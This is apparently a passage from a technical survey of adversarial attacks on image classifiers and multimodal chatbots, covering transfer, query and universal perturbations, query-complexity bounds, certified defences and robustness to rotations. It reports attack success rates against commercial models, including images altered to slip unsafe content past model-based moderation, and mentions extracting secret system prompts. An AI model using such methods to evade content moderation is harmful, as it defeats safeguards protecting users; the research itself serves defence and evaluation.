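A transfer attack needs no replies from the target. The attacker optimises δ on a substitute model to which they have full access, then submits the finished image to the target. This works when the two models make similar mistakes. Generator attacks can also use a substitute. For example, *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) optimises a change to each picture's diffusion code on a substitute classifier.

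Success depends heavily on the choice of substitute. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tests attacks on models that match photographs with captions. Images optimised on one version of CLIP, a widely used public model, succeeded 83.5% of the time against another version of CLIP but only 32.0% of the time against ALBEF, a model built differently. Images optimised on ALBEF succeeded 62.3% of the time against the first CLIP model. A single transfer rate therefore applies only to one pair of models in one direction, and doesn't measure how robust the target is.

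Chen and colleagues compared query and transfer attacks on eleven image classifiers. Their query attack used up to 720 queries per image and reduced average accuracy to 12.1%. The best transfer attack, a version of the one by Jiang and colleagues, reduced it to 17.7%. Each transfer figure is an average over many substitute models, so an attacker whose substitute closely matches the target might do as well as the query attack.

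### A definition that hides the input instead

Query and transfer attacks normally fit δ to each image, so the attacker can see the input even though the model is hidden. Tai, in a paper on the limits of robot-control models, uses "black-box" in a different sense, for a δ that depends on the input "only via its distribution, not its realization". The realisation is the particular image that occurs, so this definition describes a distribution-only attack, and knowing δ would not help anyone work out which image it had changed.

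Tai's black-box experiment does not meet that definition, which requires hiding the input from the attacker, because it hides only the model's gradients. It uses Square Attack, with 200 queries and ε = 8/255, on camera images from four sets of robot tasks. The attack keeps the squares that change the robot's response to a particular image, so δ depends on the realisation. Tai elsewhere calls it a "non-gradient adaptive attack". A claim that relies on δ being independent of the image therefore doesn't apply to this attack.

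### What secrecy costs the attacker in theory

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as an attacker who knows the model completely. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. Only the training set and any random numbers used in training are secret. The attacker asks the model for its binary label at q chosen points, then commits to a map p that sends every input x to a changed input p(x) within ℓ2 distance ε of x. The change can depend on x, so this attacker sees the input.

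The lower bound comes from counting. The q answers can come back in at most 2^q combinations, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different maps. Suppose that no single map causes enough errors for more than a share s of the possible training sets. All the maps together then cover at most a share 2^q · s. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ therefore needs

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / s )

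If each map works for only one training set in a million, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time. The counting argument does not use the ball's shape, so it also applies to maps that rotate or recolour x, provided that s and the target number of errors refer to those changes. It does assume that each query returns one of only two possible answers. Detailed scores can take many more values, which lowers the bound.

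For some learning algorithms, s is very small. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example, so its errors in one region reveal little about its errors elsewhere. On a toy problem with two parallel line segments, Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker who wants a fixed, sufficiently large share of the possible errors needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. A straight-line classifier for the same problem gives much less protection, because two binary searches are enough to locate its line, however large the training set was. For a simplified model of a small neural network, the lower bound on queries grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

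They also found that accuracy can help the defender. Let r be the model's ordinary error rate and a the error rate that a fully informed attacker could cause. Assume that, for any point near the data, at most a share C·r of training sets produce a model that misclassifies it. The attacker then needs at least log₂(a / 3Cr) queries. With r = 1%, a = 50% and C = 1, this comes to only five queries, so the bound offers little protection unless the error rate is extremely small.

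Both results can fail when attacks transfer between models. The attacker can draw their own training set, run the same learning algorithm, and work out a map for the resulting substitute model. If that map also works for most other training sets, s is close to 1 and the required number of queries is close to zero. Similarly, if the same changed image fools models from most training sets, C·r has to be close to 1, and the bound in the accuracy result becomes negative.

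These bounds also count all the queries an attacker makes before committing to a map for the whole distribution. Square Attack's task is easier because it makes new queries for each image and needs to change only that image. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that attacking a given point is a separate problem.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, looked instead at how much each reply reveals. They studied language models and an attacker who wants to learn some hidden value T, such as the text of a secret system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Suppose that T has K equally likely values and that a reply carries at most I bits of mutual information about it. To recover T with a failure probability of at most α, the attacker needs N queries, where

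N ≥ ( (1 − α) log₂ K − 1 ) / I

Identifying the secret T among K possible values takes roughly log₂ K bits, and each query reveals at most I bits. If identifying the secret takes 100 bits, each reply leaks half a bit, and the attacker accepts a 10% chance of failure, the attack needs at least 178 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula, N ≥ log₂(1/α) / I, is simpler but wrong in general. If T is one bit and the model's reply reveals it without error, a single query is enough, but for α = 0.001 the formula gives a minimum of ten.

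Their experiments still support the basic idea that attacks need fewer queries when the model's replies reveal more. Across seven language models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the model returned only its answer, about a hundred when it also returned token probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed its full reasoning. None of these attacks changed pixels, but Chen and colleagues found something similar with images. On ResNet-50, their score-based attack beat a label-only attack that had ten times as many queries.

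The formula also assumes that the attacker starts with no information about T. An attacker who has a substitute model W needs to resolve only the uncertainty about T that remains given W, written H(T | W). If W already determines which change will work, that uncertainty is zero and the attacker needs no queries. An image attacker may not even need to identify T, because many different changes may fool the same model.

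### Transfer to commercial models

Researchers can measure whether transfer matters in practice by testing attacks on commercial image-reading chatbots, whose owners keep the weights secret. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists attack success rates from a 2023 experiment of 22% on Google's Bard, 26% on Microsoft's Bing, 45% on OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE.

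Success rates have since risen, even though the attacks now have a harder goal. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make each model describe an altered photograph as if it were a chosen picture of something else. They optimised δ for each photograph on three public models, without querying the commercial ones. An attack counted as a success if a language model gave a similarity score above 0.5 to the victim's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture. With ε = 16/255, the average success rate on ten commercial models was 77.1%.

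| Model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 81.4% |

Both limits are larger than the usual 4/255 for ImageNet classifiers, and halving the larger one reduced the attack's successes by more than a third. Accidental matches between descriptions can't explain much of the result, since two older attacks averaged success rates of only 2.1% and 0.6% on the ten models under the same scoring rule.

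A low success rate for an old attack isn't enough to show that a model is robust. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that one existing transfer attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models but only 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models, and concludes that the GPT-5 series is more robust. That may be true for this attack, but the 77.2% success rate Nie and colleagues report on GPT-5.4 makes it hard to believe that the newer series resists transfer in general, even though their task was different and the rates aren't directly comparable.

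The most recent results, from October 2026, are in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs per model. The best older attack in that comparison, MPCAttack, averaged 45.2%. Nie and colleagues had measured 64.6% for MPCAttack on their ten models. The newer models may be somewhat harder to fool, but differences between the two test procedures could also explain the lower rate.

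Letting a model reason for longer was not a reliable defence. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, their attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. They also tested image moderation by asking models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A moderation service can hide its model from someone trying to get a banned picture past it, but it can't hide the input, because that person already has the picture.

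## How much does an attacker lose by not seeing the input?

An attacker who sticks a patterned film over a camera lens needs a single δ that works on every frame. This attack cannot cause a higher average loss than an attack that fits a separate δ to each image. The gap between them depends on how often a change that harms one input also harms others.

### Two bell curves

The gap is easy to compute for a classifier that takes a single number x and outputs "positive" when x is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The two classes are equally common, and x follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, centred on 2 for positive inputs and on −2 for negative ones. The attacker may shift x by up to 1. Φ(t) denotes the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

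Without an attack, the classifier gets Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of inputs wrong. An input-aware attacker lowers every positive input by 1 and raises every negative one by 1. Both centres then lie 1 unit from the boundary, and the error rises to Φ(−1), or 15.9%. A distribution-only attacker has to pick one shift, say +1. The negative inputs move to a centre of −1, where the classifier gets 15.9% of them wrong, but the positive inputs move to 3, where it gets only 0.1% wrong. The average is 8.0%. For a fixed shift of size s, the error is

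½ [ Φ(s − 2) + Φ(−s − 2) ]

| Permitted shift | Error, input-aware attacker | Error, one fixed shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 48.9% |

A fixed shift can never push the error above 50% here, because a shift that moves negative inputs over the boundary moves positive inputs further from it. Even an enormous shift only makes the classifier give the same answer every time, and that answer is right half the time. Very small fixed shifts add almost no error, since nearly all the errors they add on one class are offset by errors they remove on the other. At size 0.1, the fixed shift adds 0.05 percentage points of error, while the input-aware attacker adds 0.6.

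The input-aware attacker in this example uses only one bit of information about each input, its class, so an attacker who knew only the class would do just as well.

The 50% ceiling comes from having two equally common classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a change that made the classifier always give the same answer would result in errors on 99.9% of inputs.

### One vector for every photograph

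Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such a change for ImageNet classifiers. Their algorithm uses the model's weights and a set of sample images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next sample image x. If the classifier already gives x + v a different label from x, leave v alone.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra vector that carries x + v across the classifier's decision boundary, and add it to v.
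4. If v is now longer than the limit allows, project it back into the norm ball.
5. Keep going through the images until v changes the label on the required share of them.

No step checks that v still fools the earlier images. Later additions can undo earlier successes, so the algorithm may need several passes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 sample images, about ten per class, to compute one vector for each of six networks, changing each colour value by at most 10/255. Adding these vectors to 50,000 other photographs changed between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of the labels. The rates on the sample images were within two points of these. Seeing each photograph could have added at most 22 points for VGG-19 and 6 for VGG-F, which would bring both rates to 100%.

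An attacker who can't see the input loses mainly by needing a larger perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector would need an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on a typical photograph. That is roughly √d times the length of the shortest vector that would fool it, where d is the number of colour values in the image. With d at about 150,000, the shortest vector has a length of about 50. Their universal perturbations were limited to a length of 2,000, which is about forty times the length that is often enough for an attacker who sees the photograph.

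A random vector of length 2,000 changed only 10% of labels on one of the networks, while the universal perturbation changed about 85%. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked at the shape of the decision boundary. For many images, they took the shortest fooling vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and scaled it to length 1. A small number of directions accounted for most of these vectors, which would have spread evenly over the whole space if the boundary ran in unrelated directions around different images. A random vector of length 2,000 built from the 100 most important directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images.

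This shared structure also explains why the attack needs so little data. A vector computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on unseen photographs. Most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels, much as in the 1,000-class arithmetic above.

In 2017 Konda Reddy Mopuri and colleagues introduced a method that needs no sample images. It searches for a bounded vector that, when fed to the network on its own, makes the neurons in several layers respond as strongly as possible, in the hope that it will swamp the features of any image. It fooled networks less often than perturbations computed from photographs did. In the same year, Jamie Hayes and George Danezis trained a generator network to turn random noise into universal perturbations, so an attacker can produce new ones without looking at the image.

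### Patterns that a person can recognise

Park and colleagues compared universal perturbations with per-image ones on ten broad ImageNet classes, aiming each at a chosen wrong label. When enlarged, the universal ones contain recognisable shapes, such as birds and the heads of dogs. Park and colleagues cut out 64 random patches and tested each separately, and the patches that looked most like the target class were the most effective. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when moved across the image, whereas per-image perturbations moved by more than eight pixels succeeded only 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

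Park and colleagues then gave every training image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the result, so the perturbation was the only link between image and label. A network trained on per-image perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained on universal perturbations. Per-image attacks therefore exploit many faint patterns that help to predict the class, and universal perturbations use far fewer of them. Accuracy fell gradually as more images shared each perturbation. It was 57.4% when eight images shared one, 34.3% when sixteen did, and 19.1% when 256 did.

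The universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than per-image attacks did. Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the label the attacker had chosen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label, and their vector for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the five other networks, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An attacker who sees neither the model nor the input can still cause many errors, but has less control over which errors the model makes.

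### Films, stickers and multimodal models

A film on a lens can also slip, stretch or fade. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that ordinary universal perturbations work poorly unless the attacker combines them with the input precisely. They instead optimised the perturbation's average effect over random rotations, rescalings, contrast changes and similar distortions of the perturbation itself. Their method estimates how often a distorted perturbation still works by sampling n distortions. To put the estimate within ψ of the true value with probability at least 1 − φ, it needs

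n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

With ψ and φ both at 0.05, this comes to 738 samples. The resulting perturbations were up to 23% more robust than those from earlier methods, although Xu and Singh tested them in simulation rather than with printed stickers.

The newest universal attacks target models that read both images and text. *LAMP* (2026) attacks prompts that contain several images, and trains its perturbation to work even when the attacker controls only a few of them. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds one vector to every image and consistently substitutes one word in the texts. It learns both changes on a substitute model and dataset, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target model or its inputs. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimises an image perturbation and a prompt perturbation together to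 make a model give one fixed reply whatever the image and question. Attacks that change both the text and the image require a more powerful attacker than those that change only the image.

### When it helps to choose at random

Against a fixed classifier, a distribution-only attacker can't do better by drawing δ at random than by using the best fixed δ, because the expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed choices of δ. In the bell-curve example, choosing between shifts of +1 and −1 by coin toss causes an error of 8.0%, the same as either shift alone.

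Tossing a coin helps the attacker when the defender can respond. If the attacker always adds 1, a defender who knows this can move the boundary from 0 to 1, and the error goes back to 2.3%. If the attacker tosses a coin, half the inputs of each class shift in each direction, so the best possible boundary is still 0 and the error is still 8.0%. The attacker can therefore guarantee an error of at least 8.0% against every classifier by choosing at random, while a predictable shift guarantees only 2.3%. By keeping the boundary at 0, the defender can guarantee that no permitted shift causes an error above 8.0%. Neither side can improve on this, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

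Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, apply this reasoning to an attacker who sees the image and its label but knows only which family the target classifier belongs to. A generator network learns to attack a representative classifier from that family, while the classifier learns to label the attacked images correctly. Bose and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the loss function, the distance measure and the family of classifiers are all convex, and if the generator can be any function that respects the limit on perturbation size. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't form a convex family, so the theorem is only a guide in practice.

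In general, the generator has to make random choices to reach equilibrium. Linear classifiers are an exception, because the best attack on them pushes each class's average towards the boundary. The input-aware attacker in the bell-curve example did the same.

On CIFAR-10, the trained generator succeeded 87.0% of the time against networks with a known architecture but unknown training data, compared with 84.0% for the best older attack. Adversarial training mattered much more than the choice of attack. The generator raised the error of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

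### Training against shared perturbations

As a defence, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them at random to half of the training images, and trained the network further. The network learned to resist those perturbations, but a new one computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before. After another round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%.

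Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, treated this chase as a game. Their training keeps the perturbations from all earlier rounds so that the network doesn't adapt only to the latest one. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 16 levels per colour value, this network resisted new universal perturbations better than one given standard adversarial training. To their surprise, standard adversarial training gave no protection, which they attributed to the size of the perturbations.

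These defences come without certificates. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, designed a training method called CITRUS to produce networks for which a verifier can find proofs. They call a vector a k-common perturbation if adding it makes the classifier wrong on at least k inputs. For each input, take the highest loss that any k-common perturbation in the norm ball can cause, and let E(k) be the average of these values over all inputs. If the worst universal perturbation makes the classifier wrong on κ inputs, and B is the average loss it causes, then

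B ≤ E(κ) ≤ E(κ − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1)

The worst universal perturbation is itself κ-common, so on each input the highest loss from any κ-common perturbation is at least as high as the loss from that one. This gives the inequality on the left. The others hold because every perturbation that harms κ inputs also harms κ − 1 of them, so lowering κ can only add candidates, and the maximum can't fall. The proof doesn't depend on adding a vector to the image, so it would apply equally to a single rotation angle used on every photograph.

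E(1) is essentially the per-image objective of ordinary certified training. CITRUS instead targets E(2), which ignores perturbations that harm only one input. Xu and Singh use a second lemma to reduce the computation this requires. Any perturbation that harms a particular image and at least one other is among those that harm the other images. So, provided that a wrong label always has a higher loss than a right one, it is enough to train each image against the perturbations that harm the rest of its batch.

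In each batch of five images, CITRUS runs PGD on every image and adds the resulting perturbation to the other four. It then draws a small box around each altered image and calculates the range of values each neuron could take inside the box. These ranges give an upper limit on the loss, and training lowers the sum of the limits. The boxes don't cover every harmful perturbation, so the certificates have to come from a separate check after training.

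The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a perturbation limit of 8/255. Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the classifier provably gets right when the attacker must apply the same perturbation to all five images in a group.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS, including each image's own perturbation | 50.24% | 40.06% |
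| SABR (certified training, per image) | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS (certified training, per image) | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| Class-wise universal adversarial training | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.25% | 0.0% |

Compared with the best per-image methods, CITRUS raised ordinary accuracy by about ten points and lowered certified accuracy by less than two. Nearly all of the gain came from leaving out each image's own perturbation, since adding it back lowered accuracy by 13 points. At the smaller limit of 2/255, CITRUS beat TAPS on both measures, with 83.45% against 79.76% on unaltered images and 66.98% against 66.62% certified. The very low certified figures for adversarial training show only that the verifier could prove almost nothing about those networks, not that attacks succeed on nearly every image.

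### Verifying several images together

Certifying images separately can understate a network's robustness to a perturbation shared across images. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, give an example with two images. An attacker can make the classifier get either image wrong, so separate checks certify neither, but the classifier gets at least one right under any shared perturbation.

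As a numerical example, let δ be a single number between −1 and 1. Suppose a verifier has shown that the correct label leads by at least 0.5 − δ on one image and at least 0.5 + δ on the other. Each bound is negative for some allowed δ. But the larger bound is 0.5 + |δ|, which is never below 0.5, so no single δ can cause both images to be misclassified. The bell curves have the same structure, because a shift that harms one class helps the other.

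For a real network, the verifier computes such a linear lower limit for each image and searches for the shared δ that minimizes the larger limit. If the result is zero or more, no shared perturbation fools the classifier on both images. An exact calculation would be impractical because the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons times the number of images. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, uses approximate limits and tunes them jointly, since the best limits for one image may not be the best for a pair. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) tightens the results further by splitting the problem into smaller cases.

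The certified figures in the CITRUS table come from applying RACoon to five images at a time. Their average is a valid lower bound for the whole test set, because no shared perturbation can do more damage to a group than that group's own worst one. The bound is cautious because it lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for every five images. In Park and colleagues' experiments, perturbations shared by eight images still behaved more like per-image ones than like those shared by 256. Certificates might therefore be noticeably higher if verifiers could handle larger groups.

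### A comparison with coding theory

Engineers who design error-correcting codes face a similar question. A sender turns a message into a string of bits called a codeword, and a jammer flips up to a fraction p of them. The capacity is the highest rate, in message bits per transmitted bit, at which the receiver can still recover messages reliably. If the jammer knows the code but not which codeword the sender has chosen, the capacity is 1 − H(p), where

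H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = ¼ this leaves a rate of about 0.19. *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (Chen, Jaggi and Langberg, 2014) gives the exact capacity against a jammer who sees each bit as the sender transmits it, but not the later bits. That capacity is zero for p ≥ ¼, so the capacity against a jammer who sees the whole codeword must also be zero in that range.

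*On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary* (2014) gives a short argument for a jammer that has to respect the limit on bit flips only on average. The jammer picks another codeword at random and, wherever the transmitted codeword differs from it, flips the transmitted bit with probability one half. In any code, two randomly chosen codewords differ on average in at most half of their positions, so the jammer flips at most a quarter of the bits on average. The string that the receiver gets is equally likely to have come from either codeword. A jammer who can't see the transmission doesn't know where the two codewords differ.

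A jammer who cannot see the transmitted codeword loses nothing if the sender uses a linear code, as Langberg points out in *Oblivious channels*. Every codeword in such a code has the same arrangement of neighbours, so an error pattern that works against one works against all of them. Image classifiers seem to have a milder form of this weakness, because their decision boundaries run in similar directions around different photographs.

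Langberg also considers jammers with partial knowledge, and finds that mutual information is a poor way to limit what they know. Under such a limit, the capacity drops abruptly when the permitted information rises from zero to a tiny amount per transmitted bit. For example, a jammer who looks at one codeword in a hundred learns very little on average but can make 1% of transmissions fail, which is too many for a code to count as reliable.

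The numbers themselves don't apply to images. Unlike a sender, who can choose codewords that are far apart, a classifier has no control over the photographs it receives.

### A comparison with corrupted data

Statisticians study attackers who tamper with the data that an algorithm learns from. A sample-aware attacker sees the data points before changing them, while a blind one has to choose a corrupted distribution before anyone draws the data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that the two are equally powerful in a broad sense, under these conditions:

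- Both attackers face the same rules, which set a cost for changing each value into each other value and a budget for the average cost.
- The defender can collect more data. An algorithm that needs n points against the blind attacker gets a larger sample of m points, and runs on n of them picked at random.
- Each data point has only a finite number d of values that the attacker could give it. For continuous data, this means rounding.

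The sample size that suffices is

m = O( n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴ )

where ε is the largest permitted difference in the probability of any outcome. "Equivalent" is therefore a generous word. For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and an attacker who can only delete points (d = 2), the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ points, up to a constant factor. Smaller samples may often be enough, but Blanc and Valiant show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. They give the example of estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take. If the true number is at most M, the blind attacker forces the defender to collect a sample of roughly √M points, and the sample-aware one roughly M. The finiteness condition matters too. A later paper describes a learning task on an infinite domain that an algorithm can solve with a finite sample when a blind attacker adds points, but not when a sample-aware one does.

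Random selection works here because the sample-aware attacker's advantage comes from coincidences in the points drawn, and most of these disappear when the algorithm keeps only a few points at random. A classifier labels a single photograph that the attacker has already seen, so the defender has no larger sample to select from at random.

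## Does training against pixel perturbations protect against other transformations?

Adversarial training alters each batch of training images to raise the current model's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The alterations are usually only ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations, so any resistance to rotation, recolouring or snow is a side effect. This side effect is large for some transformations and close to zero for others, and adversarial training sometimes makes the model worse at handling them.

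### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran an early test in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, or three pixels for CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under a single random transformation and under a grid search over 775 combinations of angle and shift. The grid search counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right for every combination.

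| Data | Training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| | ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| | Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| | ℓ∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |

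On CIFAR-10, training against pixel perturbations lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points and raised accuracy against the grid search by three. On digits, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training on rotations worked far better and barely lowered ordinary accuracy.

The last two columns measure different things, and a good score in one is weak evidence of a good score in the other. Suppose a classifier fails on every image, but only at 1% of the possible settings. Its accuracy is 99% under random changes and zero under an exhaustive search. Ten random guesses per image would find a failure on only about 10% of the images. The CIFAR-10 model trained on random rotations has a smaller gap, with 90.9% in one column and 58.9% in the other.

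A weak search can also make a model look more robust than it is. Against the standard CIFAR-10 model, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while the worst of ten random guesses lowered it to 20.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues combined worst-of-ten training with a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of each input, and reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet against the grid search. RobustBench doesn't rank models on this test, so it has no current leader. The test is now used mainly as part of broader tests, while other researchers work on certified accuracy under rotation.

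### Attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) asked the same question about a wider range of changes in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 models and scored them on six attacks meant only for testing: sparse pixel changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression coefficients, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. A model's score on an attack is its accuracy over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by models trained against that attack.

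On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an undefended model scored an average of 14.0 against six attacks not used in training. Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 colour levels raised this average to 42.3. Raising the training limit to 32 levels improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average on the six unseen attacks fell to 31.8, so choosing a model by its ℓ∞ score alone would have favoured the one less robust to unseen attacks. The best ℓ2-trained model averaged 50.7 on the unseen attacks, but ordinary accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training on both norms together took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

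The strength of the attack probably explains much of the difference between these gains and the rotation results. Kang and colleagues found that one ℓ2-trained model seemed to resist elastic warping when the warp was slight but failed when it was large. A slight warp changes pixel values little, so the resulting image is in or near the ball that the model trained on, while a 30-degree rotation puts the image far outside it.

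In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper and rebuilt the benchmark, ImageNet-UA, around eight core attacks on full ImageNet. A model's score is now the plain average of its accuracies under those attacks.

| Model | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average over eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ adversarial | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
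| ResNet-50, ℓ2 adversarial | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Vision transformer, ℓ∞ adversarial | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

DINOv2, a large model that learned from unlabelled images, came first without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2 had no resistance to the pixel attack but still beat both adversarially trained ResNets. Pixel robustness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The scores are averages, and accuracy can vary widely between attacks. The ℓ2-trained ResNet kept 39.7% accuracy under the JPEG attack but only 0.3% under one that overlays coloured polygons. The table is three years old, and newer image models may well have passed the top score of 27.7%.

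Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random parameters. The results tracked those on ImageNet-C, a standard test of random corruptions such as blur and noise. When they optimised the parameters, the pattern across models looked more like that of pixel attacks. For testing purposes, random snow is therefore a different threat from snow optimised by an attacker.

### A conflict that can be proved

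In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some data, training on several kinds of change at once can't make a model robust to all of them.

In the example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the sum of all d predicts it well. With α = 3 and d = 10,000, each weak feature's mean is only 0.03 from zero, yet the sign of the sum matches y 99.9% of the time.

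An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the centres of all the weak features to the wrong side. That change is far too small to flip x₀, so a classifier should rely on x₀ to resist this attacker. An ℓ1 attacker is limited by the total size of its changes. With a limit of 2, it can flip x₀, but reversing the weak features would take a total of 600, so the classifier should rely on the weak features instead. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rates against the two attackers average at least ½, which is what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

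A similar argument covers rotations and shifts when the features are arranged in a grid, like pixels. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them has no effect, and the attacker's only useful move is to send x₀ to one of N positions. A classifier that relies on x₀ to resist ℓ∞ changes then has trouble locating it. The average error is at least ½ − O(1/√N). Shifts of up to three pixels give N = 49, which is small enough for the bound's unstated constant to matter.

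This may be why the digit classifier's worst-case accuracy fell to 1.2%, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and their result also assumes an input-aware attacker.

The conflict was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on CIFAR-10, using whichever attack caused the higher loss on each image: ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, or the rotations and shifts described above. At test time, the attacker could also choose the more damaging attack for each image. A model trained only on ℓ∞ changes kept 8.7% accuracy, while the jointly trained model kept 65.7%. Without a trade-off, the jointly trained model could have reached 71.0%, which was the ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy against ℓ∞ changes alone. The jointly trained model classified every attacked training image correctly, so much of its remaining weakness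 was a failure to generalise to new images.

An attacker who combines rotation with pixel changes does better than one who chooses between them. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between a smaller rotation and smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. The digit model had lost only half a point of accuracy on unmodified images, from 99.4% to 98.9%.

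### Training on a perceptual distance

Joint training needs a list of attacks in advance, and its cost grows with the list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to do without one. They replaced the pixel ball with the set of images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. If φ(x) is the list of a network's normalised internal activations for image x, the attacker must satisfy

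‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

This set is appealing because different kinds of changes that people notice about equally have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances. A pixel ball large enough to contain them all would be too large to train on.

On the 100-class ImageNet subset, Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five of their test attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. Perceptual training used none of these attacks.

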